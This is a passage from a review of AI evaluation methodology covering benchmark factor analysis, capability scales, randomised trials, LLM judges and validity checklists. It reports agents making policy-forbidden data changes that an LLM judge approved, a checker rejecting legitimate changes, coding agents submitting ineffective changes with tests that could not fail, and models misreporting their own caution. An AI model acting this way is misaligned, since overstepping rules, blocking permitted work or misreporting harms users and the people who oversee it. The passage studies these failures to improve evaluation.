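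Parallel analysis kept only one factor. The largest eigenvalue was 9.53, far above the cut-off of 1.79 from random data, but the next was 0.91, below its cut-off of 1.57. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks had their highest loadings on the same one. Terminal-Bench Hard, which the original plan had classed as economic, and AA-Omniscience, a test of broad knowledge that penalises wrong answers, also loaded strongly on that factor. AA-Omniscience had a higher loading (0.69) than τ³-Banking (0.54) or τ²-Bench (0.50). So even if we accept three factors, this one is not specific to economic work.

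### Predicting a hidden benchmark

For the last question in the table, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. One prediction used a single index, the average of the eleven scores, and another used three factors extracted from them. Zhu divided the models into five groups and, for each group, extracted the factors and fitted the prediction formula using only the other four groups, so no model's scores were used to fit the formula applied to it.

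With *ridge regression*, a linear method that keeps its weights small to avoid fitting noise, the single index explained 77% of the variance in economic scores and the three factors explained 81%. Using the three factors instead of the index reduced the average squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). The error fell for all four benchmarks, although the interval for τ²-Bench included zero. The average reduction was almost the same with one configuration per base model (0.038) and with another linear method (0.036).

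The result reversed with methods based on decision trees, which sort models into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a factor is above a certain level. The three factors now had a larger error than the single index, by 0.23 or 0.18 depending on the method, and did worse on all four benchmarks. Trees usually need more data than linear formulas, and Zhu had only about 77 models to fit each one. They also predicted less accurately than ridge regression even with the single index. The linear result is therefore more credible, but because the gain depends on the method, it is weak evidence of how many capabilities exist.

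The factors also improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks, by an average of 0.048, so the extra information is not specifically economic. Some of it may come from closely related benchmarks, since Terminal-Bench Hard was available to predict Terminal-Bench. Zhu did not run the stricter test of hiding all four economic benchmarks at once.

### Zhu's two-test protocol

Zhu recommends that anyone who builds a benchmark run two tests on it, using the scores and release dates that leaderboards already publish:

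1. *Structural test.* Adjust every benchmark for release date, run a factor analysis that allows the factors to correlate, and check whether the new benchmark separates from the general factor.
2. *Predictive test.* Hide the new benchmark and predict it from several factors, extracted afresh for each group of models. Check whether this beats the average of the other benchmarks, with an interval that excludes zero. Use a linear method, and report the results from trees as well.

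In Zhu's reading, a benchmark that passes both tests adds a construct. One that passes only the predictive test shares something beyond general ability with other benchmarks but does not form a factor. One that passes neither mostly measures general progress again.

The economic benchmarks failed the structural test and passed the predictive one. To see how this can happen, suppose a general ability accounts for 72% of the variance in each of twelve benchmarks, and two of them also share a small skill that accounts for another 9%. The second-largest eigenvalue would be only about 0.35, so parallel analysis would miss the skill. But even if we already knew a model's general ability, its score on one of the two benchmarks would help predict its score on the other, reducing the unexplained variance from 0.28 to 0.25. The predictive test can detect an improvement this small if it is consistent,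 while the structural test requires a skill to affect many scores or affect a few strongly.

Sample size, which Zhu also cites because 96 models are few for the structural test, can explain only part of the disagreement. With unlimited random data, every eigenvalue would be 1, so a second eigenvalue of 0.91 would fail however many models Zhu added.

The protocol gives benchmark builders a procedure, which most of the frameworks do not. But it suits a benchmark that resembles existing ones better than one that measures something new. The first good test of whether models can tell when a joke has gone too far, for example, might require a skill that no other benchmark does. Several factors would then predict its scores no better than one index, and a single test cannot form a factor by itself. The builder could conclude that the test adds nothing, even though it measures a skill the others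 miss. Zhu acknowledges that a benchmark for a construct missing from the other tests needs an outside criterion. The builder should also check reliability first, because scores that are mostly random noise would be just as hard to predict.

Zhu's results suggest that a single index captures most of the differences between models, but that the separate scores still carry some information. A buyer choosing between models released at about the same time should compare only those models, because a ranking that mixes old and new models mainly reflects release dates.

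### One scale for many benchmarks

Factor analysis needs models that have taken all the same tests, which is why Zhu's sample shrank from 421 to 96. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoided this by assuming from the start that one number can describe a model's capability. The researchers, from the research organisation Epoch AI and from Google DeepMind, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That fills only 19% of the table. Their equation resembles item response theory, but it uses each benchmark's average score instead of individual answers:

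score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 at high effort has 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, GPT-4 should score 31% and GPT-5 should score 79%.

Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks on a common scale. If model A has been tested only on an easy benchmark and model C only on a hard one, an analyst can still compare them through a model B tested on both. The scale can therefore track progress for longer than any one benchmark stays useful. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year on it, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Capability on the scale also predicted METR's time horizons better than most individual benchmarks did, explaining 85% of the variance, compared with a median of 62% for the 18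 benchmarks with enough data.

The prediction errors show differences between models that a single score leaves out. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which requires understanding images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A buyer choosing an AI coding assistant by the general scale alone could easily have picked the wrong company.

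Ho and colleagues also point out that the scale depends on how people group questions into benchmarks. Splitting a benchmark in two doubles the weight of its questions. The scale probably overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly every model scores close to zero on them. It also leans towards mathematics and reasoning, as the available benchmarks do. Adding ten image benchmarks might change the order of the leading models.

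The single scale and factor analysis are useful for different purposes. The scale is suited to measuring the overall pace of progress, where the specific strengths of individual models matter less. It cannot support a claim about reasoning as distinct from knowledge, because it treats the two as one capability.

### When a benchmark changes

Benchmark builders replace faulty items, add harder ones and change scoring rules, so a score on a new version may not mean the same as that score on the old one. *Linking* puts both versions on a common scale by testing the same models on each. Costa used the equation

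g(new score) = α + β × g(old score) + error

where g is a transformation such as a logarithm. If β is 1, the new version shifts every score by the same amount on the transformed scale, and an analyst can correct for it by adding a constant. If β is not 1, the new version also stretches or compresses the differences between models.

METR revised its time-horizon measurements from version 1.0 to 1.1, and seven systems in Costa's data had results on both. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of the new results against the old was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. When a time horizon doubles on the old version, it therefore grows by a factor of about 2.3 (2^1.206) on the new one. If horizons doubled every seven months on the old version, the same progress would double them every 5.8 months on the new one. A forecaster who joined the old and new results without linking them could mistake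 the change of test for faster progress.

Seven systems are too few to establish the size of the change. The slope stayed between 1.126 and 1.275 when Costa left out each system in turn, so the result did not depend on any single system. But the method assumes the old scores have no error, and random error in them pulls the estimated slope towards zero, so the true slope could be higher.

The choice of scale also matters. Costa compared six models on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with different questions and more answer options. The slope linking scores on the two tests was 0.976 on a scale that allows for scores levelling off near 0% and 100%, 1.312 on raw percentages, and 1.984 on a logarithmic scale. Depending on the scale, an analyst could report that the new test only shifts the scores or that it nearly doubles the differences between them. MMLU-Pro may also measure a somewhat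 different construct, which no linking equation can correct.

Costa calculated that with the six or seven shared systems available, an analyst has an 80% chance of detecting a slope that differs from 1 by about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference with the same probability would take 23 shared systems for the MMLU comparison and 31 for METR's, if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same. Choosing systems from across the whole range of old scores could change these numbers. Anyone who revises a benchmark would benefit from planning the set of shared systems before retiring the old version, since companies may later withdraw the systems.

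The same concern applies to the single scale, which in effect links 38 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues required each model to have scores on at least four benchmarks, but this does not guarantee that any two benchmarks share 23 models.

### Profiles based on what each task demands

The methods described so far all infer capabilities from differences among a group of models. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) started with the questions instead. They wrote rubrics for rating questions from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more on 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, understanding other minds and volume of work. GPT-4o then applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might get a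 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers select items that place no higher demand on any other scale. They plot the model's success rate at each level of demand and fit a curve. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Repeating the hardest questions hundreds of times would lower its average score from 62% to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3, because its success rate at each level would not change.

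Adding other models does not change a model's profile either, because Zhou and colleagues calculate it from that model's own answers. By contrast, a factor score depends on which models are in the sample, which is a problem with a small, fast-changing population of related models. The profile also allows simple explanations. For example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a task that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because it falls short on the second scale.

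The annotations also help check content validity. A set of civil service examination questions meant to test logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of the other scales. Some benchmarks of reasoning about time covered too narrow a range of difficulty to distinguish good reasoning from very good reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues tested their approach by predicting whether each of 15 models would answer a given item correctly. On items similar to those used to fit the predictions, the AUC averaged 0.84, about the same as for a language model they trained on the text of the questions. When they held out whole tasks, the AUC was 0.81 for the demand levels and 0.79 for the trained model. On entirely new benchmarks, the AUC from demand levels fell to 0.75, and the AUC from the alternatives fell much more. The profiles therefore help most on unfamiliar tasks, where evaluators most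 need them, although their predictions are also less accurate there.

The method moves much of the uncertainty from the models to the annotations. GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with the consensus of five human raters. That is high, but GPT-4o and the raters used the same rubrics, and people chose where to put the levels on the fixed scale, so the agreement does not show that "level 4 reasoning" is a real property of a question.

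### Telling the demands apart

*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, by John Burden and colleagues, introduced an earlier method in 2023 that dealt more directly with items that make several demands. Suppose an agent in a simulated arena fails to find food that is both far away and hidden behind a wall. The failure could come from poor navigation or from forgetting that hidden objects still exist. If the agent reaches distant food in plain view but misses nearby food behind a wall, navigation is probably not the problem. The method starts with a range of plausible values for each capability and uses every success and failure to narrow that range. It triangulates within one system by inferring a capability from tasks that combine demands in different ways. Experts had to model each task, which limited the method's scale.

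*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) combines this inference with automatic annotation. It subtracts each demand from the model's corresponding capability to get a margin, then combines the margins into a chance of success. The result depends heavily on how the margins are combined. Suppose a long word problem gives a model a margin of +3 for reading and −2 for arithmetic. If strengths can compensate for weaknesses, the margins average +0.5 and the chance of success is 62%. If the lowest margin sets the limit, the chance is 12%. The paper uses a rule that can be set anywhere between these extremes.

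They began with 18 capabilities. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash annotated the items separately and did not agree reliably about two of the capabilities, so the researchers dropped those. The demands for the remaining 16 tended to rise together, because hard questions often require many abilities at once, and the researchers merged the 16 capabilities into eight. This is the general-factor problem again, among questions instead of models. If every item that requires planning also requires memory, no amount of data from those items can show which of the two a model lacks. Benchmark builders could reduce the problem by writing items in which the demands vary separately, such as long plans with nothing to remember and short plans with much to remember.

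## Comparing tests with other kinds of evidence, and reading disagreement

Most benchmarks give a model fixed questions and use a program or another model to mark the answers, so they tend to share faults. Evaluators can also run trials with people, watch people use a system, ask experts to review its work, or read the record of what an agent did. These methods mostly have different faults, so their agreement with a benchmark is stronger evidence than agreement between two benchmarks. For example, memorised answers can raise a model's score on several coding benchmarks, but they are little help to a programmer with a new problem.

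### What trials, field tests, experts and records can show

In a randomised trial, chance decides which people get access to an AI system. If the groups' performance then differs by more than chance would explain, the access probably caused the difference. A benchmark can't establish this, because it has no users. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that such a trial does not by itself show how the system produced the effect, or whether other people, tasks or model versions would give the same result. The outcome also needs to be a valid measure. The paper describes a real effect on a poorly chosen outcome as "a credible answer to the wrong question". If researchers judge code quality only with a style-checking program, their trial will miss the same problems as a benchmark that uses that program.

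Trials need many participants. With 30 people in each group, researchers have about a one-in-three chance of detecting an improvement of 0.4 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance threshold, and about a one-in-ten chance at the 0.5% threshold that the paper recommends for new claims.

A trial can also become less reliable when people decline to take part. METR, which also produced the time-horizon measurements, found in early 2025 that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down by 20%. It began a larger trial that August, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the new data gave an unreliable signal of the tools' effect. More developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the estimated benefit too low. METR had also cut the pay from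 $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably measure how long a task took when a developer ran several agents at once.

A later pilot gave everyone AI and randomised which model they used. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster, using one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Nobody had to work without AI, but this design cannot measure how much either model adds to unaided work. The pilot also covered only one task.

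*Field testing* means observing people as they use a system under partly controlled conditions over several days or weeks. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for studying how people adapt to AI and act on what it produces. Leaked test questions matter less in field tests, since no developer can anticipate what thousands of people will type. But field tests are slow and expensive, and results from even thousands of participants do not necessarily show how AI affects a whole profession or economy.

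Experts can notice problems that nobody wrote a test for, such as working code that colleagues would struggle to maintain, but they can also approve work with faults that a measurement would have caught. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that coding agents had made to improve software performance. Of 30 accepted changes, 18 delivered the improvement on the main workload, while nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse. Tests accompanied 28 of the changes, but in 17 cases they also passed on the original code, so they could not show that the change had worked.

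A record of an agent's actions can show which files or database entries it changed, regardless of what it told the user, but someone still has to decide what the agent should have changed.

### Models' descriptions of themselves and their behaviour

Psychologists have long compared people's questionnaire answers with their behaviour, and researchers have done the same with language models. Most of these studies used questionnaires written for humans, so a mismatch could mean either that models describe themselves badly or that human traits do not suit them. Juan Manuel Contreras tried to separate these explanations in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Contreras wrote 300 questions about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for.

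Each of the 25 models answered every question 30 times, in separate conversations. A factor analysis of the answers produced five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The questionnaire was excellent by the usual internal standards. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of reliability based on how closely the answers to a trait's questions correlate, was at least 0.93 for all five traits.

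Contreras then collected 2,500 responses to 20 ordinary prompts that gave the models a chance to show these traits. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the responses, and three LLM judges rated all of them, except that no judge rated models from its own company. Across models, the people's ratings had an average correlation of 0.51 with the judges' ratings, but only 0.09 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18) with the models' self-descriptions. For example, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

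Counting words gave a similar result. Models that described themselves as wordy hardly wrote more than others (a correlation of 0.12). Bias in the ratings can't explain this, because word counts involve neither raters nor judges. The study covers only 20 prompts and 25 models, several of them closely related, but it is good evidence against using a model's answers about its own caution to support a claim that it is cautious.

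### Four ways to score the same agent runs

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, kept the behaviour the same and changed only the scoring. Two models from OpenAI acted as customer-service agents in tau2-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and handled 90 airline and retail tasks. Repeating each task with different safeguards produced 2,160 conversations, which Im scored in four ways:

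- *Native scoring* compares the final database, and the actions the task required, with a correct answer prepared in advance.
- *An LLM judge* reads the conversation and the agent's actions, but has no correct answer.
- *A judge with the policy* also reads the company's rules.
- *A rule-based check* asks only whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent made one.

In one conversation, a customer asked the agent to cancel a reservation, and the agent did so even though the airline's rules did not allow it. The conversation was smooth and polite, and the LLM judge passed it. Native scoring failed it because the database was wrong, and the rule-based check flagged a change that should not have happened.

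When the judge scored the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with native scoring on only 56.2% of conversations. Im's counts imply that the judge passed about 96% of all conversations. If it had passed every one, it would have agreed with native scoring 53.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.07 between the judge and native scoring and about 0.8 between the judge's first and second verdicts.

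These figures alone don't show which method was wrong. Im and a colleague therefore labelled 120 conversations without seeing any of the scores. They answered three separate questions, and settled their disagreements in a meeting. The table shows how often each method agreed with the final labels, after weighting the sample to represent all 2,160 conversations:

| Scoring method | Was the request handled correctly? | Did the agent follow the policy? | Was it right to change, or not change, the data? |
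|---|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| LLM judge | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% |
| Judge with the policy | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% |
| Rule-based check | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% |
| Always answering "yes" | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% |

Im concludes that the methods measure different properties, which is reasonable for native scoring and the rule-based check. But the LLM judge did barely better than always answering "yes" on two of the questions and slightly worse on the third, so there is little sign that it measured any of the three properties.

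The annotators confirmed 11 cases in which an agent changed data when it should have refused. The judge passed all 11, with or without the policy. The rule-based check caught all 11, but this is weak evidence of its accuracy, because a case counted only if the agent had made a change that the task did not call for, which is what the rule detects. The 53 cases where the annotators thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data are a fairer test. The rule caught 24 of them. In most of the others, the agent was right to make a change but made the wrong one, or made it at the wrong time.

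A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, did better but still passed six of the 11 forbidden changes. When Im also gave it the policy, it passed none of them, but it failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the annotators considered fully correct.

The action records also helped explain why the safeguards did not significantly reduce forbidden changes. In one retail conversation, a checking model rejected a legitimate change five times because its input did not show that the order was still pending. The model received only the first 800 characters of each message, and the order's status was at character 950, a problem that no overall score could have revealed.

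### Automatic tests and maintainers' judgement

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, gives an agent a real problem from an open-source project and runs automatic tests on its solution. In practice, a maintainer (someone responsible for the project) decides whether to accept a change. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects whether they would accept 296 solutions by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each solution.

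They also reviewed 47 solutions by human programmers that the projects had accepted years before, and accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers are therefore an imperfect standard, so METR adjusted the models' acceptance rates by dividing them by 0.68. Across the five models, about 56% of attempts passed the tests, and the maintainers would have accepted about 21%, or roughly 31% after the adjustment. METR calculated an average gap between tests and maintainers of 34.9 percentage points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it.

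The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 solutions, and METR's margins of error don't account for this uncertainty. A 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%. At 55%, the adjusted gap would be about 18 points, and at 81% about 30. The gap is therefore less certain than METR's standard error of 2.7 points suggests, but it is substantial at either end. If maintainers accepted some of the old human solutions because they recognised them, the true gap would be smaller.

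METR also checked whether the tests rejected good solutions. The maintainers reviewed 31 failed solutions to 27 problems and would have accepted a solution to only one of the problems. The tests were therefore much better at rejecting bad solutions than at confirming good ones. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, so the acceptance rates do not describe current agents. METR found only weak evidence that the gap was growing, and that evidence mostly disappeared when the analysis included only models that had been the best available at their release.

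### A framework that needs four kinds of evidence

Evaluators who combine different kinds of evidence have to decide what to do when some of it is missing. Hughes and Nguyen (2026), in *Triangulating Evidence for Machine Consciousness Claims*, address this in the Triangulated Consciousness Assessment Stack, a framework for judging how likely it is that an AI system is conscious. It combines four streams of evidence:

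- *Behavioural:* the system's answers to questions based on theories of consciousness, each in several wordings.
- *Mechanistic:* signs inside the system of processes that those theories consider important.
- *Perturbation:* whether the behavioural results change as predicted when researchers alter the test conditions.
- *Observer:* how much of people's impression that a system is conscious comes from its style, for example from emotional language.

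The published trial, on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, ran only the behavioural and perturbation streams. The behavioural stream had three questions in five wordings each. For each question, Hughes and Nguyen calculated

score = average − 0.7 × standard deviation

so that a model loses marks if its results depend on the wording. The overall score was 0.803 out of 1. Asking the model to play a conscious being barely changed it, which was the intended result for this negative control.

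The model then failed all four perturbation tests. For example, its description of itself changed to match prompts suggesting that it was more conscious or less so, when it should have stayed the same. Three of the four failures were what Hughes and Nguyen call inversions, in which the result moves in a direction that undermines the original score. Someone who had run only the behavioural stream would have seen a high, apparently stable score.

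To run the mechanistic stream, the researchers would have needed access to the model's internal workings, which OpenAI does not provide. An evaluator could get this access by choosing a model with public weights. The researchers would also have needed to decide what counts as a sign of each process in such a system. The observer stream would have required human raters who did not know which system had produced each answer, a record of the stylistic cues in the answers, and a statistical model to estimate how strongly those cues affected the ratings.

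The framework does not allow an estimate of how likely the system is to be conscious without the observer stream, so Hughes and Nguyen gave none. This rule is sensible, and few other frameworks state one like it. The two streams they ran were also less separate than the design suggests. Both relied on the model's written answers, and GPT-5.2 Pro itself scored the behavioural stream, a limitation that Hughes and Nguyen acknowledge.

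### Finding out why two measures disagree

Some disagreements come only from the choice of scale. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap between expensive and cheap models can shrink on one measure of a capability and persist or grow on another. Suppose an expensive model fails 0.1% of tasks and a cheap one fails 1%, and these rates later fall to 0.001% and 0.1%. The difference in success rates shrinks from 0.9 percentage points to about 0.1, but the cheap model goes from failing 10 times as often as the expensive one to failing 100 times as often. Both descriptions are correct. Someone who checks every result may care more about the difference in success rates, while someone who wants an agent to work alone for a long time may care more about the ratio of failure rates.

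If the disagreement remains on a common scale, the evaluator should next estimate each measure's reliability to find out how much of the disagreement is random error, which limits how high their correlation can be. In the questionnaire study, the reliability of the people's ratings ranged from 0.31 to 0.62 across the five traits, so even a perfect match between self-description and behaviour would have produced correlations of only about 0.55 to 0.78. After correction for unreliability, the correlation for verbosity rose from 0.40 to 0.71, so much of the apparent mismatch may have been noise. The correlations for the other four traits stayed between −0.18 and 0.26, so noise does not explain why they were low. The figure for verbosity is still uncertain, since Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. Two methods can also conflict because one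 detects smaller effects, as happened with Zhu's two tests of whether a benchmark adds anything new.

Reliable measures may still disagree because people use one name for two constructs. Evaluators can check for this by asking reviewers to judge the suspected constructs separately. METR's maintainers gave a main reason for each solution they rejected, and these reasons included both poor code quality and failure to fix the problem. A rejection for poor code quality did not necessarily mean the automatic tests were wrong, because working code and maintainable code are different things. But if a solution passed the tests and maintainers rejected it for not fixing the problem, the tests had failed to measure even the narrower construct, whether the code worked. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the share of solutions that maintainers accepted barely rose, but many more solutions failed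 only on code quality instead of failing the tests, which is progress that the acceptance rate alone would not have shown.

An evaluator can look for a method effect by measuring the same construct with different methods. Contreras's questionnaire included statements for models to agree or disagree with and short scenarios in which they chose what to do. Both were meant to cover the same tendencies, but they ranked the models in unrelated orders (an average correlation of −0.067). The format therefore strongly affected what models reported about themselves, and the mismatch between those reports and the models' behaviour may be partly due to using a questionnaire at all.

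A third measure can help to identify a method effect. For responsiveness, the models' descriptions of themselves correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's, although judges and people correlated at 0.59. Suppose one trait explains all these correlations, and its loadings on self-description, the judges' ratings and the people's ratings are a, b and c, each between 0 and 1. Then

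correlation of self-description with people = ac

(self-description with judges) × (judges with people) = ab × bc = ab²c

Because b² cannot be more than 1, the first quantity should be at least as large as the second. But the first was 0.18, and the second was 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. Self-descriptions and LLM judges' ratings may therefore share something that people's ratings lack, such as an idea from training of what a helpful assistant is like. Differences in length and formatting did not explain the shortfall. With only 25 models, however, chance could have produced it, so the method effect is plausible but not established.

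One of the measures may also be invalid. The evaluator can check for this by testing the measure on cases where the right answer is clear and comparing it with a rule that requires no judgement. Im's LLM judge failed both checks. It approved all 11 forbidden changes, and it did about as well as a rule that always answers "yes". Its disagreement with native scoring is therefore not a reason to doubt native scoring. But native scoring also makes errors. In about 11% of conversations, it failed an agent that the annotators thought had handled the request correctly, and in another 7% it passed an agent that they thought had not.

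If both measures are sound, the system may really behave differently in the two settings. The evaluator can check by using the same measure in both. With the safeguards turned off, Im's rule-based check found forbidden changes in 58 of 300 airline conversations but only 2 of 240 retail ones. The agents and the rule were the same, so the difference came from the settings. Policy often required the agent to refuse in the airline tasks, but rarely in the retail ones. An evaluator who tested the agents only on retail tasks could have concluded that they rarely break rules.

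METR's comparison still needs this kind of check. Human programmers usually revise their work after a maintainer comments on it, but the models had only one attempt, so part of the gap could come from the test conditions. To find out, researchers would have to let agents respond to the comments and then ask the maintainers to review the solutions again.

More measurement would not settle some of the disagreements. Im's annotators read the same policy and the same conversations but often disagreed about whether the agent had complied. They met, agreed on a narrower definition and tried again, but kappa was still only 0.31. Part of the difficulty was deciding whether an agent complies if it breaks a rule and then corrects the mistake. They decided that it does, counting only the final state. Another company could reasonably decide otherwise, and its labels would then favour different scoring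 methods. The problem is worse for consciousness, because nobody has a set of AI systems known to be conscious or not conscious on which to test a measure.

Even when the errors are known, someone has to decide which matter more. In Im's labelled sample, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy missed six forbidden changes and wrongly failed 11 fully correct conversations. With the policy, it missed none and wrongly failed 40. Giving the judge the policy therefore prevented six misses but added 29 false alarms. Counting only these two kinds of error, providing the policy is worthwhile for a similar mix of conversations only if a missed forbidden change harms the company at least about five times as much as a false alarm.

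## What benchmark builders do, and what a full procedure would require

Researchers ran most of the checks described so far on benchmarks that others had already published. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) looked at how much checking benchmark builders do themselves.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

The researchers began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024. They kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". They then used GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to remove papers that did not fit, such as those about computing speed, which left 522. From these, 29 experts kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

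One main reviewer answered a fixed set of questions about each paper, and a second reviewer repeated the work for a random 46. The average kappa between them was 0.524. This version of kappa assumes that reviewers who guess will choose every answer equally often, so on a yes/no question 0.524 means that they agreed about 76% of the time. The following shares are therefore approximate:

| What the paper did | Share of the 445 |
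|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave a definition that is widely agreed (52.2% of those with one) | 40.8% |
| Offered any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others on a similar subject | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Compared the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

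The 53.4% is a generous count because it includes papers that used real programming problems or whose authors argued that their design captured what users want. Those are reasonable arguments about content, but neither requires comparing scores. Triangulation requires a comparison with another benchmark, and only about a third of the papers made one.

The 16.0% figure matters more here, because it means that about five papers in six gave no estimate of the random error that can hide agreement between benchmarks. The remaining papers did not necessarily estimate reliability either.

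Builders also preferred answers that a program can mark. Exact matching, in which a response counts only if it is identical to the official answer, was used in 81.3% of the benchmarks, and 40.7% used no other scoring method. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The review omits benchmarks that companies released without going through a conference, so it describes academic practice better than it describes the tests in a developer's release report.

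### The checklist

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist with eight parts, and tried it on GSM8K, a popular set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren:

| Part of the checklist | What they found for GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Clear, but nobody separated reading comprehension from logical reasoning |
| Measure only the phenomenon | The builders gave their model a calculator, but did not make it part of the benchmark |
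| Build a representative set of items | Varied problems that people checked, but no reworded versions |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Not a concern, as the builders wrote the problems from scratch |
| Prepare for contamination | No private items; models later did much worse on new problems of the same kind |
| Use statistics to compare models | Several runs, with standard deviations |
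| Analyse the errors | Not done |
| Justify construct validity | A comparison with earlier problem sets, but no account of how school mathematics relates to reasoning in general |

They concluded that GSM8K is generally valid for grade-school mathematics and less clearly valid for "logical reasoning". The conclusion is plausible, but it rests mainly on how the builders designed and documented the benchmark. Nobody had to show that GSM8K scores agree with scores on another test of school mathematics or differ from scores on a reading test.

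Builders who used the checklist would still have caught many of the faults described in earlier sections. For example, Bean and colleagues point out that the American mathematics contest AIME bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A benchmark made only of AIME problems would barely test arithmetic with large numbers, where models struggle. A builder who described the full range of problems before choosing any would notice the gap.

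The checklist offers less help with triangulation. One item calls for builders to "compare similarities and differences" with existing evaluations, which a builder could do in a paragraph. The item does not require a reliability coefficient or set a level of agreement. Bean and colleagues do not expect every benchmark to meet every item, and suggest that builders publish the completed checklist as an appendix with a reason for each omission. Readers could then at least distinguish checks that the builder considered and rejected from checks the builder never considered.

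### Safety benchmarks

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, and they describe their counts as indicative rather than precise. They found that 170 tested only for dangers the builders already knew about, using fixed triggers such as a standard list of harmful requests. Only two were designed so that they could reveal an entirely unforeseen danger. In 143 benchmarks the model gave a single reply, although people who get harmful help from a chatbot may do so over a long conversation.

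Only 79 of the 210 (38%) tied their definitions or indicators to an outside framework, such as a regulation or an established theory. This may help explain the weak agreement that Desai and colleagues found among safety benchmarks, because builders who each define "bias" for themselves can easily end up testing different things.

For 166 benchmarks, the main or only result was a pass rate. A pass rate gives the same weight to a rude remark as to instructions for a weapon. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between degrees of harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the distinction.

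Yu and colleagues suggest adjusting results for how often each kind of request occurs in real use:

adjusted frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

The paper applies this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. The model refused 84.8% of requests for sexual content, which made up 5.93% of a public collection of real conversations, and 80.6% of requests involving violence or extremism, which made up 0.79%. The formula gives about 0.0090 for sexual content and 0.0015 for violence or extremism, so users would receive sexual content about six times as often. But the paper prints 0.0012 and 0.0115, which reverses the order. The method is still useful, and readers can find the mistake only because the paper prints the inputs beside the results.

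The same paper includes a worked benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers in distress. For conversations about suicide attempts, it estimates that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol is 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5, although both models fell below the "good" standard in 12.5% of cases. The difference comes from the number of teenagers who use each product. The estimated harm per conversation is about 0.34 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 5. The total might help a regulator decide which company to inspect first, while a parent choosing a chatbot would want the figure per conversation. Both figures depend on an LLM judge whose marks matched an expert's on 77% of only 30 responses.

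### What standards bodies recommend

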